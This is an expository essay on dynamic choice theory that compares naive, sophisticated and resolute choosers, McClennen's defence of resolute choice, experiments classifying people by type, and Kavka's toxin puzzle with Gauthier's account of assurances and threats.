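# Resolute choice and internalized values as commitment without outside enforcement

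## Plans, temptation and three ways of choosing over time

Commitment without outside enforcement means keeping a plan, promise or agreement that nobody could punish the agent for breaking. People commonly do this, for example when they repay a lender who has forgotten the loan or stick to a diet that no one else knows about. Whether it is also rational is a question for dynamic choice theory, which studies how choices made over time fit together or undermine one another. Chrisoula Andreou (2022) notes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that a commitment rules out some options, and so can seem either redundant or irrational. It adds nothing if the best option is still available, and otherwise it keeps the agent from choosing something better.

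### A tree with two choices

A decision tree shows choices in the order they arise. Each choice is a node, the branches leaving it are the options, and every path ends in an outcome. Suppose a student, Mara, has an exam the next morning and a game on her phone. In the afternoon, she values an evening of study at 10 and an evening lost to the game at 4. She can also buy a timed lockbox for the phone. Buying it takes away 2, so an evening of study with the phone locked away is worth 8. At nine o'clock, if the phone is within reach, playing will seem better to her than studying. By breakfast, studying will seem better again.

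Her decision tree has two nodes. In the afternoon she either locks the phone away or leaves it on the desk. Locking it away gives the evening a value of 8. If she leaves it out, she reaches the second node at nine o'clock, where she either studies (a value of 10) or plays (a value of 4).

Backward induction solves such a tree from its last choice to its first. At nine o'clock Mara will play, because that is what she will then prefer, so the method removes the branch on which she studies with the phone beside her. Leaving the phone out is therefore worth 4 and buying the box is worth 8, so in the afternoon she should buy the box. The method uses her nine o'clock preferences only to predict what she will do, and her afternoon preferences to judge how good the result is.

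A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She aims for the 10, leaves the phone on the desk and ends up with 4. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan among those she will carry out. She buys the box and gets 8. If nobody sells such a box, she gets 4 like the naive chooser, though she predicted it. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would now choose differently if she were starting afresh. She leaves the phone out, studies anyway and gets 10.

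Resolve is therefore worth 2 to Mara when she can buy a lock and 6 when she cannot. A sophisticated chooser who is certain to give in would pay up to 6 for the lock. If she thinks she has a chance *p* of resisting, leaving the phone out is worth 4 + 6*p* to her, which is more than the lock's 8 when *p* is above two-thirds.

All of these figures are based on Mara's afternoon preferences, and the arithmetic doesn't establish that those preferences should take priority. They should because Mara rejects her nine o'clock ranking both before and after she has it. Temptation here means a temporary change of preference that the agent rejects before and after it happens. A value change is a lasting change in what the agent cares about, which the later self endorses. If Mara had decided at nine that exams do not matter, and still thought so ten years later, the figure of 4 would be a poor measure of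 her evening.

The standard illustration is Homer's Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to stay for good, and has his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws his situation as a tree of the same shape as Mara's. He would most like to sail past unbound and reach home. His second choice is to reach home after the humiliation of the ropes, and the worst outcome is life on the island. A naive Ulysses sails unbound and never gets home, while a sophisticated one orders the ropes. On the encyclopedia's account, a resolute Ulysses would also order the ropes, because the song changes his attitudes too thoroughly. Resolute choice is a live option in milder cases like Mara's.

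### Where the types come from

The naive and the sophisticated chooser both go back to the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with Ulysses's order to his crew. Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over time and draws up the plan that seems best today. In general, he will not follow that plan if he is free to reconsider, even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz called a person who fails to notice this a "spendthrift". A person who does notice can use precommitment, a step taken now that removes or penalizes a later option. He can also use "consistent planning", which means giving up the ideal plan for the best one he will actually follow. Later writers usually put both strategies under sophisticated choice, since precommitting is itself a plan that one can expect to carry out.

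McClennen (1990), in *Connections*, a chapter of the book that defends resolute choice at length, credits Strotz with the distinction between myopic (that is, naive) and sophisticated choice. The resolute chooser has no place in Strotz's scheme. Strotz held that following a plan merely because it was once the best is irrational if it is no longer the best. Philosophers call the principle behind this separability: a choice should depend only on what lies ahead, never on earlier plans or on outcomes no longer possible. Formal decision theory often builds it in from the start. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, treats each node as the first node of a fresh tree, so that what the agent does there makes no reference to what the agent earlier meant to do. On that approach a conflict between plan and action cannot even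 arise. (Hammond also points out that real trees, like those in chess, are mostly too big for anyone to analyse to the end, so backward induction on a complete tree is an idealization.)

### How a preference reverses

Strotz argued that the best plan can change even when the facts have not, because people weigh a future pleasure by its distance from the present, and that distance shrinks as time passes. The weight I give to champagne on my birthday may depend on the date or on how far off the date is, and in the second case it shifts as the day approaches. Strotz proved that a person will confirm the original plan at every later date only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that a pleasure *t* years away is weighted by *k* to the power *t*, with *k* fixed. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

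Other ways of discounting can reverse the agent's preference as time passes. Suppose someone can have a reward of 5 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 13, and that a reward's value today is its size divided by one plus the delay in days.

| Seen from | Value of 5 on day 10 | Value of 10 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Day 5 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Day 8 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Day 10 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

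Both values rise as the rewards come nearer, but the small reward's curve steepens earlier and crosses the larger reward's on day 8. The person prefers to wait before that day and prefers the small reward after it. With a constant discount rate, the curves never cross. If each day of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the larger reward is worth about 1.46 times the smaller one on every day up to day 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experimental work on humans and other animals suggests that crossing curves are common. The entry's example is a worker who always means to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first.

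*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example with work instead of rewards. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people are apt to put it off. The paper's model multiplies everything that is not immediate by a single number, β. In February both dates are in the future, so people compare 7β hours with 8β and choose the seven. On April 1 they compare 7 with 8β, and anyone whose β is below seven-eighths will postpone. A later review, *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), says that the model is not literally correct, as no model is, but is proving useful in many settings. It also notes that Strotz was concerned with inconsistent preferences in general and not with this bias in particular.

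Real people are probably partly naive and partly sophisticated. They pay for clinics and for Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes that tie up money until the holidays. Only someone who expects to give in to temptation would want these. Yet the same people predict that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today.

Foresight does not always help, either. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper shows that when the pleasure comes at once and the harm later, the sophisticated chooser can do worse than the naive one. Suppose a bottle of wine gives its owner 4 units of pleasure if opened this year, 7 next year and 12 the year after, its last good year, and that he counts any later pleasure at half. The naive owner plans to wait for the 12, which feels like 6 now and beats 4. A year later he compares 7 at once with 12 halved, and opens the bottle. The sophisticated owner foresees that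 he would open it next year, so he compares 4 now with 7 halved and opens it now. He gets 4, the naive owner gets 7, and a resolute owner, who sticks to the plan of waiting, gets 12.

### What can hold a plan in place

Four different things could keep Mara studying at nine o'clock, though people often don't distinguish them in everyday talk. Her father might threaten to take the phone away for a month if she plays. This is enforcement, a penalty or barrier that someone other than the agent imposes. She might have bought the lockbox, a precommitment device, which affects the same choice through her own earlier action. She might rely on resolve, studying because she decided to, even though the phone is there and she would still rather play. Or she might care enough about the subject that the game hardly tempts her. In that case, an internalized value, one she holds as her own and acts on without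 outside reward or penalty, has changed what she wants at nine o'clock.

Strotz had already noticed something like the difference between the last two. He supposed that most people start life with inconsistent discounting and learn thrift from parents and social pressure. In some of them the training changes their tastes, and they no longer look for ways to bind themselves. Others keep their old tastes and learn only to behave consistently, with lapses into the familiar "splurges, binges, and extravagances". Some decision theorists would drop this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory argues that if an agent cares about honouring past commitments, that concern should be included in the description of the outcomes, which would make resolve one more preference.

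Precommitment also often depends on outside enforcement, which matters for anyone too strong to punish. Ulysses's ropes hold because the crew will disobey him. The worker in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice can sign up for automatic pension deposits, but they bind only if the scheme charges a penalty for early withdrawal. Strotz counted going into debt as a form of precommitment and added that it works because the debtor cannot default, which means it depends on the creditor. An agent beyond the reach of outsiders therefore loses most means of precommitment as well as outside enforcement.

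### Two test cases

Two invented situations strip away the outside supports on purpose, and most of the theories of commitment have to say something about them.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects questioned separately by the police, but it fits any agreement that each of two parties can keep or break. Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that party gets 5 and the other gets 0. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and there is no court to enforce the agreement and no reputation at stake. Each party does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the agreement. Andreou discusses these dilemmas alongside versions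 within a single life, where a person's unrestrained choices at different times add up to a bad result for that person.

The other case comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will check for the intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you can keep it even if you change your mind and don't drink. You would happily suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, so drinking will only make you ill, and you know this at midnight. The contract also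 forbids you to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, arrange to forget the relevant facts, or give yourself an outside incentive to drink. Forbidden incentives include an irrevocable promise to somebody, a legal agreement that gives all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, and a killer hired to kill you if you don't.

Neither case involves temptation in Mara's sense. No craving distorts the judgement of someone who leaves the toxin in the vial, or of someone who breaks an agreement with a stranger and walks off with 5, and both may feel no regret the next day. Yet in both cases an agent whom others could count on to follow through would do better than one who decides afresh each time. Without the father, the court, the hired killer and most of the locks, what could make such an agent keep to the plan, and would it be rational to do so?

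## McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen argued that keeping to the plan can be rational because agents who do so end up better off by their own standards. He made the case in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* and developed it in a 1997 article, "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules". He rejected separability, which rules out resolute choice.

### The pragmatic argument

McClennen judges a way of choosing by its results, measured by the agent's own preferences. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007) splits this test into two claims. The first is that a rational procedure must bring success, and the second is that a procedure that brings success is rational for that reason. Defenders of the standard theory already rely on the first claim when they reject circular preferences because a trader could drain the money of anyone who had them. McClennen applies the same test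 to the standard theory itself.

McClennen then compares resolute and sophisticated choosers on the same decision tree. They act the same way when the best plan needs no resolve. When it does, the resolute chooser does better because she gets the best plan without paying for a lock, as in Mara's case.

A sophisticated chooser will object that the best plan was never available. Mara knows that she will play, so studying with the phone beside her isn't one of her options. Verbeek, setting out McClennen's side of the argument, asks why it isn't. Her books are on the desk and nobody will stop her from opening them. If the plan fails, it is because at nine o'clock she weighs studying against playing as though she had never made a plan. She loses the best plan because she respects separability, and McClennen concludes that she should give up the principle.

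McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, made the same complaint about rules in general. Under the standard theory, a rule can only be a "maxim" for choice, so people who would all gain from treating it as binding end up with a second-best outcome.

### Four conditions on choice

The book states the dispute in terms of conditions that a rational agent might be expected to meet:

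- Reduction: the agent treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as a single gamble with the same final chances. A 25% chance of getting an 80% chance of a prize counts as a 20% chance of the prize.
- Agreement of normal and extensive form: she aims for the same outcome whether she picks a complete plan all at once (the normal form) or makes each choice as she comes to it (the extensive form).
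- Dynamic consistency: if she accepts a plan at the start, she still accepts what remains of it at each later choice, as long as she has learned nothing unforeseen.
- Separability: at each later choice, she accepts exactly those continuations that she would accept if the tree began there.

McClennen proved that agents can satisfy the last three conditions together if and only if their preferences meet the standard requirements, including stability. Among other agents, naive choosers give up dynamic consistency because they abandon their plans partway through. Sophisticated choosers give up the agreement of the two forms because they would pick the best plan if they could bind themselves to it in advance, but pick a lesser one when they have to carry it out themselves. McClennen gives up separability and keeps the rest.

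### A choice between $3,000 and $4,000

People can also abandon a plan when their tastes haven't changed. Suppose Ruth enters a two-stage lottery. At the first stage she has a 75% chance of ending with nothing. If she gets through, she chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the first stage, the two plans amount to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people prefer the second plan at that point, but many of the same people want the sure $3,000 once they reach the second stage.

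Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. It conflicts with expected utility theory, on which an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, preferring the sure sum means that *u*(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × *u*(3,000) greater than 0.2 × *u*(4,000), so anyone who wants the $3,000 on arrival should also plan for it.

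People who switch must be weighing the chances differently. Suppose Ruth values every dollar equally but gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.26, a 25% chance a weight of 0.29 and an 80% chance a weight of 0.61. Beforehand, the plan to gamble is worth 0.26 × $4,000, or $1,040, and the safe plan is worth 0.29 × $3,000, or $870. On arrival, the gamble is worth 0.61 × $4,000, or $2,440, and the sure sum is worth $3,000.

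The tree needs an early way out to distinguish the three types of chooser. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, use such a tree with prizes of £30 and £50. In Ruth's version, she may swap her place in the lottery before the first stage for a ticket that pays $3,020 if she would have got through that stage and $20 if not. The ticket always pays $20 more than the safe plan, so it is worth $890 to her.

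| Chooser | Before the first stage | If she gets through | Worth to her at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps her place, meaning to gamble | Takes the $3,000 | $870 |
| Sophisticated | Swaps it for the ticket | Has no choice left to make | $890 |
| Resolute | Keeps her place, meaning to gamble | Gambles | $1,040 |

Whatever the draw, the naive Ruth ends up $20 poorer than she would have been with the ticket. The sophisticated Ruth avoids that loss, but she would pay up to $150 to anyone who could hold her to the gamble. The resolute Ruth takes the gamble without that help.

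However, all the figures in the last column are Ruth's valuations at the start. If she is resolute, on arrival she gives up $3,000 for something she then values at $2,440. Mara could at least say that she rejected her nine o'clock ranking both beforehand and afterward. Ruth can't give that reason for ignoring what she now wants, since neither of her rankings is a craving.

### Two readings of resoluteness

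On one reading, Ruth still prefers the $3,000 when she gambles, and acts against that preference because she had decided to. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito finds this reading in McClennen's book, where the resolute agent treats her initial evaluation as "dispositive" of her later one. McClennen also calls the earlier self a "controlling self", in a passage that Piper discusses in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*.

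In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a different kind of agent, who regards the risk she has already run as "consumed" but still relevant. When Ruth arrives at the choice, she compares the two complete gambles, including the 75% chance of nothing that she has just survived, rather than comparing $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000. She gets $870 and $1,040 again, so she prefers to gamble and needs no willpower to do it.

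The two models differ in ways that matter for a theory of commitment, although Lotito treats them as substantially equivalent because they lead to the same choices. Machina's Ruth acts on what she wants, which depends on the risks she has already run as well as on what could still happen. Her earlier decision plays no part in her choice. A critic could also include the past risk in the description of the outcomes ("$3,000 after running that risk") and say that she has kept separability. McClennen needs something stronger, and his 1997 article sets aside the agent who just has a taste for following rules.

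### When both selves gain

If the earlier self is in control, why should the later one obey? McClennen's answer, on Piper's account, is that the later self has an incentive of her own to comply when resolve gives the best result for both. Verbeek reports the condition in a strict form: McClennen counts an outcome as best only if the earlier and later selves can agree that it is. Lotito, in a separate paper on games, works with a similar definition, on which the resolute outcome is better for every party than the one that sophisticated players would reach. (McClennen himself linked resolve to cooperation between persons in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*.)

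Both in the afternoon and at nine o'clock, Mara would rather study without having paid for a lockbox than study with the phone locked away and the money gone. Both selves therefore do better with resolve than with the box. The nine o'clock Mara would do better still by playing the game. But if she were someone who played whenever the phone was in reach, the afternoon Mara would have known it and bought the box, and she would not have been able to play anyway.

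That reasoning depends on the box being available. If no shop sells one, a Mara without resolve spends the evening playing, which is what she wants at nine o'clock. By her ranking at that time, she gains nothing from resolve. Yet by the afternoon ranking, this is the case where resolve is worth most, 6 instead of 2. McClennen can add that both selves have a stake in avoiding a running conflict with each other, though how much that matters will vary from person to person. His argument therefore persuades the later self mainly when a lock is on sale. It is weaker without one, and an agent beyond the reach of outsiders will often have no lock available.

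Suppose someone offers to hold Ruth to the gamble for $100. Both before and after the first stage, she would rather stick to the gamble by resolve than pay for this lock. But her two selves don't both prefer resolve to the ticket, because after the first stage she would rather have the ticket's $3,020 than a gamble she values at $2,440.

McClennen also limits dynamic consistency to cases where the agent has learned nothing unforeseen, so if the school cancels the exam at eight o'clock, Mara may put her books away. The plan must have been worth adopting, too. Bratman's conditions for standing by a plan are narrower still. McClennen doesn't claim that everyone can be resolute. He calls weakness of will a "sign of imperfect rationality" in the 1997 article, as quoted in Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. A person who knows that she will give in still has good reason to buy the box,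 but on McClennen's view she can't cite her weakness as proof that the best plan was irrational.

### The case for separability

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave separability much of its appeal with a 1968 example, which Lotito retells. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get some prize, Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 you announce what you would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 you draw a white ball, and at 9:05 you choose. Should your choice at 9:05 depend on what Q was, or differ from what you announced at 8:55?

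Most people want to answer no to both questions, because you can no longer win Q and nothing has happened that you hadn't allowed for. Those two answers amount to separability and dynamic consistency, and anyone who accepts both must also accept the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory that Ruth's preferences violate. Peter Hammond built his defence of the standard theory on this connection. He argued that a choice should depend only on what is still to come, because that is all it can affect. On his view, Ruth's preferences are mistaken, and resolve is a poor remedy for them.

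Machina replied that the argument assumes its conclusion. Ruth becomes inconsistent only if she reconsiders halfway as though the rest of the decision tree had never existed, and someone whose preferences are not separable has no reason to reconsider this way. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, also denies that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory are general requirements of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing good means to one's ends.

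Raiffa's questions also test separability for lost prizes but not for earlier plans. Letting a lost prize sway a choice does seem odd, much more so than letting an earlier decision sway it, since people make decisions partly to settle what they will do later. McClennen could concede much of Hammond's case about lost prizes and still hold that plans matter, although he would then have to explain to Ruth why her own plan should carry weight in her choice.

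Another defence of resolute choice uses money pumps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade to a computer he prefers. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C, and ends up with the same computer and $97. Some versions of the pump work even on an agent who correctly expects every offer.

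A resolute Alex could stop the money pump by deciding in advance which computer to end up with and turning down the last trade. Anyone who uses money pumps to show that circular preferences are irrational must therefore rule out resolve. Johan Gustafsson tries to do so in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) by defending the view that what is rational at a choice depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. On this view, an earlier plan cannot make an option that Alex now likes less the one he should take. McClennen has to say that it can. The two sides disagree about what a plan is for, and calculating Alex's losses won't settle that. Rabinowicz's *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) concludes that such arguments fail to show that a constraint is inherently rational. If so, they can prove neither that Alex is irrational nor that resolve is rational.

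In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak lets an agent care about the overall shape of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is, which allows preferences like Ruth's. R. A. Briggs objected in 2015 that such agents can end up with a strategy that does worse than another available one in every possible case. The sophisticated Ruth does this if she pays $100 to have someone hold her to the gamble, because she could have gambled unbound and been $100 richer whatever happened. Briggs also argued that these agents lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak answered that neither point makes them irrational, but granted that their preferences have drawbacks. Resolve would save Ruth the $100 but wouldn't simplify her decisions, since a resolute chooser has to keep in mind parts of the decision tree that a separable one could forget.

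Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a compromise in 1995 called "wise choice". A wise chooser accepts that adopting a plan may change what she later prefers, and predicts whether it will. If Ruth expects to follow through on her plan, she keeps her place in the lottery. If she expects to want the $3,000 despite the plan, she takes the ticket. Verbeek points out that wise choice requires giving up both separability and the agreement of normal and extensive form. It also answers a practical worry that McClennen's advice is dangerous for people who overrate their own resolve, since those who abandon a resolute plan halfway end up exactly where the naive chooser does.

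### Can success prove a procedure rational?

Verbeek attacks McClennen's starting standard, which judges a procedure of choice by its results. He begins with an objection by David Velleman, who held that anyone who picks a procedure for its results is already choosing by some procedure, and so assumes what they meant to establish. Verbeek hesitates to go that far, because a committed pragmatist can reply that only results could count in favor of a procedure, and that there is no further truth about which one is correct.

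Verbeek's own objection compares action with belief. A careful investigator can reach a false conclusion and a careless one can hit on the truth, so truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be rational. Verbeek thinks the same is true of success and action. Gauthier had denied the parallel, arguing that a person may see that she would be better off with a badly supported belief, but nobody can see that an act will turn out better and still think it irrational. Verbeek replies that a life that goes well should be compared with a stock of true beliefs, which nobody can knowingly increase by ignoring the evidence. He still holds that a procedure is rational only if the agent justifiably believes it will succeed.

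McClennen could probably accept that conclusion. Verbeek's next question, how we know that the resolute chooser got the best outcome, is harder for him to answer. She ranked it first at the beginning but lower later. Verbeek describes three people whose preferences reverse in the same pattern and argues that each should choose differently.

One of them tries to keep her largest possible regret small, where regret is how much better she could have done in the same event by choosing otherwise. She can take lottery B now or go on to a choice between A and C.

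| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three lotteries | Largest regret, A and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

A has the smallest figure at the start, but C has the smallest once B is gone. Verbeek says she should stick to A. She judges outcomes by what she might have had, so B belongs in the comparison even after she has passed it up.

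The second case is Hammond's potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and stop, would next prefer to abstain, and would crave the drug once he had started. He should be sophisticated and abstain, because stopping would take more willpower than he will have, and because addicts mostly deplore their addiction. The third case, which Verbeek borrows from Gauthier, is Mark, a boy who finds girls repellent and has noticed that older boys do not. He could avoid becoming like them by enrolling in an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate. Verbeek advises him to do nothing, because his values are going to change and he has no good reason to defend his present tastes against that change.

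These verdicts are hard to dispute, and the order of preferences alone cannot explain them, because the order is the same each time. McClennen's requirement that both selves agree on the best outcome partly meets the objection. It stops the young Mark from binding the older one, who will not think a life without girls is the best available. But Verbeek finds the requirement too narrow, because he thinks the regret-avoider should be resolute even though she has no agreed best outcome. He suspects that success is one consideration among several, and that a defensible theory would permit all three ways of choosing, each in the appropriate circumstances. McClennen therefore has to decide whose ranking to use before he can count anyone's gains, and his pragmatic standard does not determine which one.

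### Which type are people?

Economists have tried to find out how many people choose in each way. In a study published in 2009, Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, some of them built like Ruth's. The students made their choices and also bid for the right to play each tree, in an auction that gave them a reason to bid what it was worth to them. The bids help tell the types apart, because a sophisticated student should bid less for a tree if she foresees abandoning its best plan. Hey and Lotito then looked for the type that best fitted all 24 of each student's answers.

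Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 people, mostly students in Rome. Each participant divided €40 between two options with known probabilities. One option was then picked at random, and the participant divided the money they had put on it between two more options. They did this 27 times with different probabilities. Hey and Panaccione added a myopic type, who treats the first division as if it were the last.

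Two further experiments did not tell participants the probabilities. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues had students in Bari judge them from flickering coloured squares on a screen, and paid one group but not the other. In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2020) had 58 people divide tokens among three colours of ball, which tumbled in a transparent machine. He then told them one colour that had not come up and let them redistribute their remaining tokens.

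| Experiment | People | Resolute | Sophisticated | Naive or myopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 40% | 10% | 50% | not a separate type |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | 55% | 23% | 23% | not a separate type |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | 36% | 2% | 5% | 57% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | 24% | 0% | 9% | 67% |
| Georgalos | 58 | very few | most of the rest | a few | about half |

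The classifications are less certain than the percentages make them look. Hey and Lotito note that people in such experiments give a different answer to the same question roughly 25 to 35% of the time. An agent who follows expected utility theory never faces the conflict, so her type has no meaning. Of the 28 York students who clearly departed from the theory, 15 were classified as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated. In Rome, one type fitted significantly better than the others for only about half the participants, though 61% of those were resolute. Georgalos's results also conflict with those of the other studies. Most of Georgalos's participants were sophisticated, whereas 21 of the 25 paid students in Bari who did not fit expected utility were resolute, so the share of each type may depend on the task as much as on the people.

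Even a reliable count of resolute people would not show whether they were overriding their present wishes. Hey and Lotito model a resolute student as someone who values every option from the start of the tree, which fits both a person who does so and Machina's agent, who has nothing to override. The York students also had 15 minutes to study each set of trees, and nothing in the laboratory tempted them the way the phone tempts Mara.

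The counts also cannot show that resolve is rational, since most people might be making a mistake. Hey and Panaccione acknowledge that their data cannot determine which of a person's conflicting preferences are the true ones. They suggest that if most people are resolute, governments might have less need to intervene in people's decisions, but only if people's initial preferences are the ones that matter.

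## Whether a useful intention makes the later act rational

McClennen and Gauthier both rely on the premise that if it is rational to form an intention, and nothing unexpected happens before the time to act, then it is rational to carry it out. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, calls this the Rational Action Principle and states it as holding whatever the agent prefers when the time comes.

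Most intentions can't test the premise, because the same facts are reasons for both the intention and the act. If it's going to rain, the rain is a reason both to intend to take an umbrella and to take it. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the reason for the intention is not a reason for the act. You win a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, but drinking it gets you nothing except a day's illness.

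### Kavka's argument

Kavka thought that without a trick such as hypnosis, winning the money would be impossible or extremely difficult. You know at midnight that drinking will only make you ill. Nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no reason to do and good reason not to do, so you cannot form the intention to drink.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about what people can intend. Kavka defends it by treating an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, so our reasons limit what we can intend much as our evidence limits what we can believe. A large reward wouldn't enable you to intend to drink the toxin, just as it wouldn't enable you to believe that you are seven feet tall. If intending were like giving yourself an order, you could watch the clock and give the order at midnight. In his story you try something like this, gritting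 your teeth and muttering that you will drink, and it looks hopeless. You also think of intending to drink and then changing your mind in the morning, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink and at most intends to intend.

Levy points out that the puzzle may be a case where a rational intention is impossible to form. Arguing that intending to drink must be possible because it is rational therefore begs the question.

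### The best way of deliberating

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, agrees that a clear-headed person can't intend what she believes will be irrational, but he rejects Kavka's claim that she will have no good reason to drink the toxin. In his main example, adapted from Hume, one farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's ripen a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbour, and will never meet anyone from the area again. Once she has helped him, helping her in return will only make him worse off, so he won't do it if he considers only future consequences. She can see this, so she doesn't help him, and they both harvest alone.

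The farmer could get her help by giving a sincere assurance. (Gauthier assumes that he is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity.) He would do best if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it. He can do each of these things, but he can't plan to do both, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere. The best plan he can choose is to assure her and then help.

Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by everything that follows from using it, including the offers it lets a person make. A farmer who keeps useful assurances gets help with his crops that he wouldn't get if he decided afresh each time. Gauthier concludes that keeping the assurance is rational because the better way of deliberating leads to it. McClennen argues similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both think that rationality requires you to drink the toxin if you did well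 to adopt the plan, but many philosophers find this so implausible that they count it against the theory. Even Bratman, who otherwise defends sticking to plans, would not drink the toxin.

Gauthier tries to make the conclusion easier to accept with a comparison. Suppose that before midnight you could have someone strap you to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer to release the toxin in the morning, and that this would convince the donor. A million dollars would be worth a wretched night and a day's illness. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier argues that it is rational too.

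Gauthier's couch example proves less than he wants, because someone strapped to the couch has no decision to make in the morning. It shows only that arranging in advance to swallow the toxin is worthwhile, which Kavka never denied. A critic can also agree that intending to drink would be best, if you could do it, and still call the drinking irrational. Gauthier answers that, on the critic's view, rational people would have to outwit their own rationality. He thinks an account of good reasoning is better if reasoning that way helps people get what they want rather than hindering them.

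### Assurances that worked and threats that failed

As it stands, the premise justifies too much. If it is rational to make a threat, and the threat fails in a way the agent knew it might, the premise implies that she should carry it out, however much it hurts. Gauthier once accepted this and defended nuclear deterrence on that basis. In *Assure and Threaten* he withdraws the defence and limits the premise. When the time comes to act, the commitment binds the agent only if her life will go at least as well if she carries it out as it would have gone if she had never made one.

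In invented figures, harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, getting help and returning it 8, and getting help without returning it 10. Gauthier's second story is about a lane that both farmers use and maintain. The neighbour plans to stop doing her share because she expects the farmer to need the lane and mend it alone. He threatens to let it decay if she stops. Suppose shared upkeep is worth 8 to him, mending the lane alone 5, and a ruined lane 2.

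| Commitment | If he carries it out | If he had never made it | If he breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance, after the neighbour has helped | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Threat, after the neighbour has ignored it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

When the neighbour has helped him, he has every reason to think giving the assurance was a good idea. He should return the help, because 8 is better than 5, even though he could now have 10. When she ignores his threat, he learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time. He should not let the lane decay, because 2 is worse than 5.

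This way of deliberating lowers his expected payoff. If a sincere threat had a 90% chance of working, its expected payoff would be 7.4 (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2), compared with 5 for saying nothing. But he can't sincerely make the threat because he knows he wouldn't carry it out.

Someone deciding whether to keep a commitment should compare keeping it with having made no commitment at all, not with having made the best one he could. Suppose he offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If he refused to pay whenever he realized he had offered too much, nobody would deal with him. As long as he would rather have the thing for $100 than not have it, he should pay. But if he promises to meet someone no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he can rationally break the promise, because he would have done better to promise nothing.

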